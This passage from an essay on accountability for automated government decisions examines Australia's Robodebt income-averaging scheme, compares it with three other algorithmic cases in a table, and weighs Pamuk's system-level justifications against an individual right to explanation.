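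Australia's Robodebt scheme needed no machine learning. It averaged people's income and so billed some casual workers for money they did not owe. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years before.

The scheme began in 2015, although government lawyers had warned the year before that the law did not allow averaging of this kind. By early 2017 welfare advocates and journalists were explaining the flaw in public, and that year a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. But the government did not appeal those rulings and the tribunal did not publish them, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. The government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful.

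The Australian government later agreed to refund or cancel more than A$1.7 billion in debts for over 400,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

| Case | Main obstacle to understanding | Forum | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch and Revoke | Secrecy, perhaps with intrinsic opacity behind it | Federal court | A ruling against the wider policy, but no public account of the tool |
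| A-level grades | Need for expertise, though the idea was simple | Protesters, press and Parliament | Government withdrew the grades within days; two officials left |
| Allegheny tool | Need for expertise | Researchers, who had no power over the county | Experts still disagree, and no public forum has judged the tool |
| Robodebt | None in the rule itself; secrecy about the legal advice | Tribunal, Senate, Federal Court, royal commission | Government ended the scheme after four years, then paid refunds and compensation |

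Accountability failed in Robodebt even though anybody could follow the rule. The agency behind the Allegheny tool disclosed a great deal without having to answer for its choices. English students and Australian welfare recipients both had a simple complaint and their own evidence for it, yet the students won in four days while the welfare recipients waited years. The students were all angry at once, many had parents who vote, and correcting their grades cost the government little. Robodebt letters went out to people one by one, many of them poor, and the government was counting on the money. Four cases can't prove that these differences decided the outcome, but none of these differences has to do with how hard the software was to understand.

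### Where a defence of the system falls short

Even the simplest public defence depends on figures that most people cannot check. If the welfare office counted as honest only those claimants who won an appeal, the table might show 20 honest people instead of 150, and the minister could easily defend the lower threshold. Detecting this would take someone with access to the files and enough statistical training. Pamuk criticises transparency because it makes the public depend on experts, but her own proposal does too. It needs auditors whom the agency neither chooses nor pays, and few agencies give outsiders access as Allegheny did.

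Voters may also approve of an injustice after hearing an honest defence of it. A government could announce that it is willing to revoke 20 students' visas by mistake to catch one supporter of a terrorist group. Many citizens might agree, since the mistakes would harm only people who cannot vote. Pamuk admits that system-level justifications will not always empower the public, and she wants political forums to work alongside the courts, which protect individual rights. People whom the majority does not mind harming would have to rely mainly on the courts.

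A good defence of the system also does not give a reason to someone the system has wronged. If the office lowers its threshold to 70 and convinces everyone that this is fair, the woman with the honest claim still loses her payments and does not know why. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to an explanation. Pamuk sets this right aside because she thinks the larger questions of power arise at the level of the system.

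The office could meet both demands by using the score only to choose whom to investigate, much as the tax office chose returns to audit. An investigator who stopped the woman's payments would have to give her a reason she could dispute. The 150 honest claimants would each spend an afternoon being investigated but keep their income, though the office would have to pay for 300 investigations. A parole board does not have that option, because its scores predict future behavior, which cannot yet be investigated.
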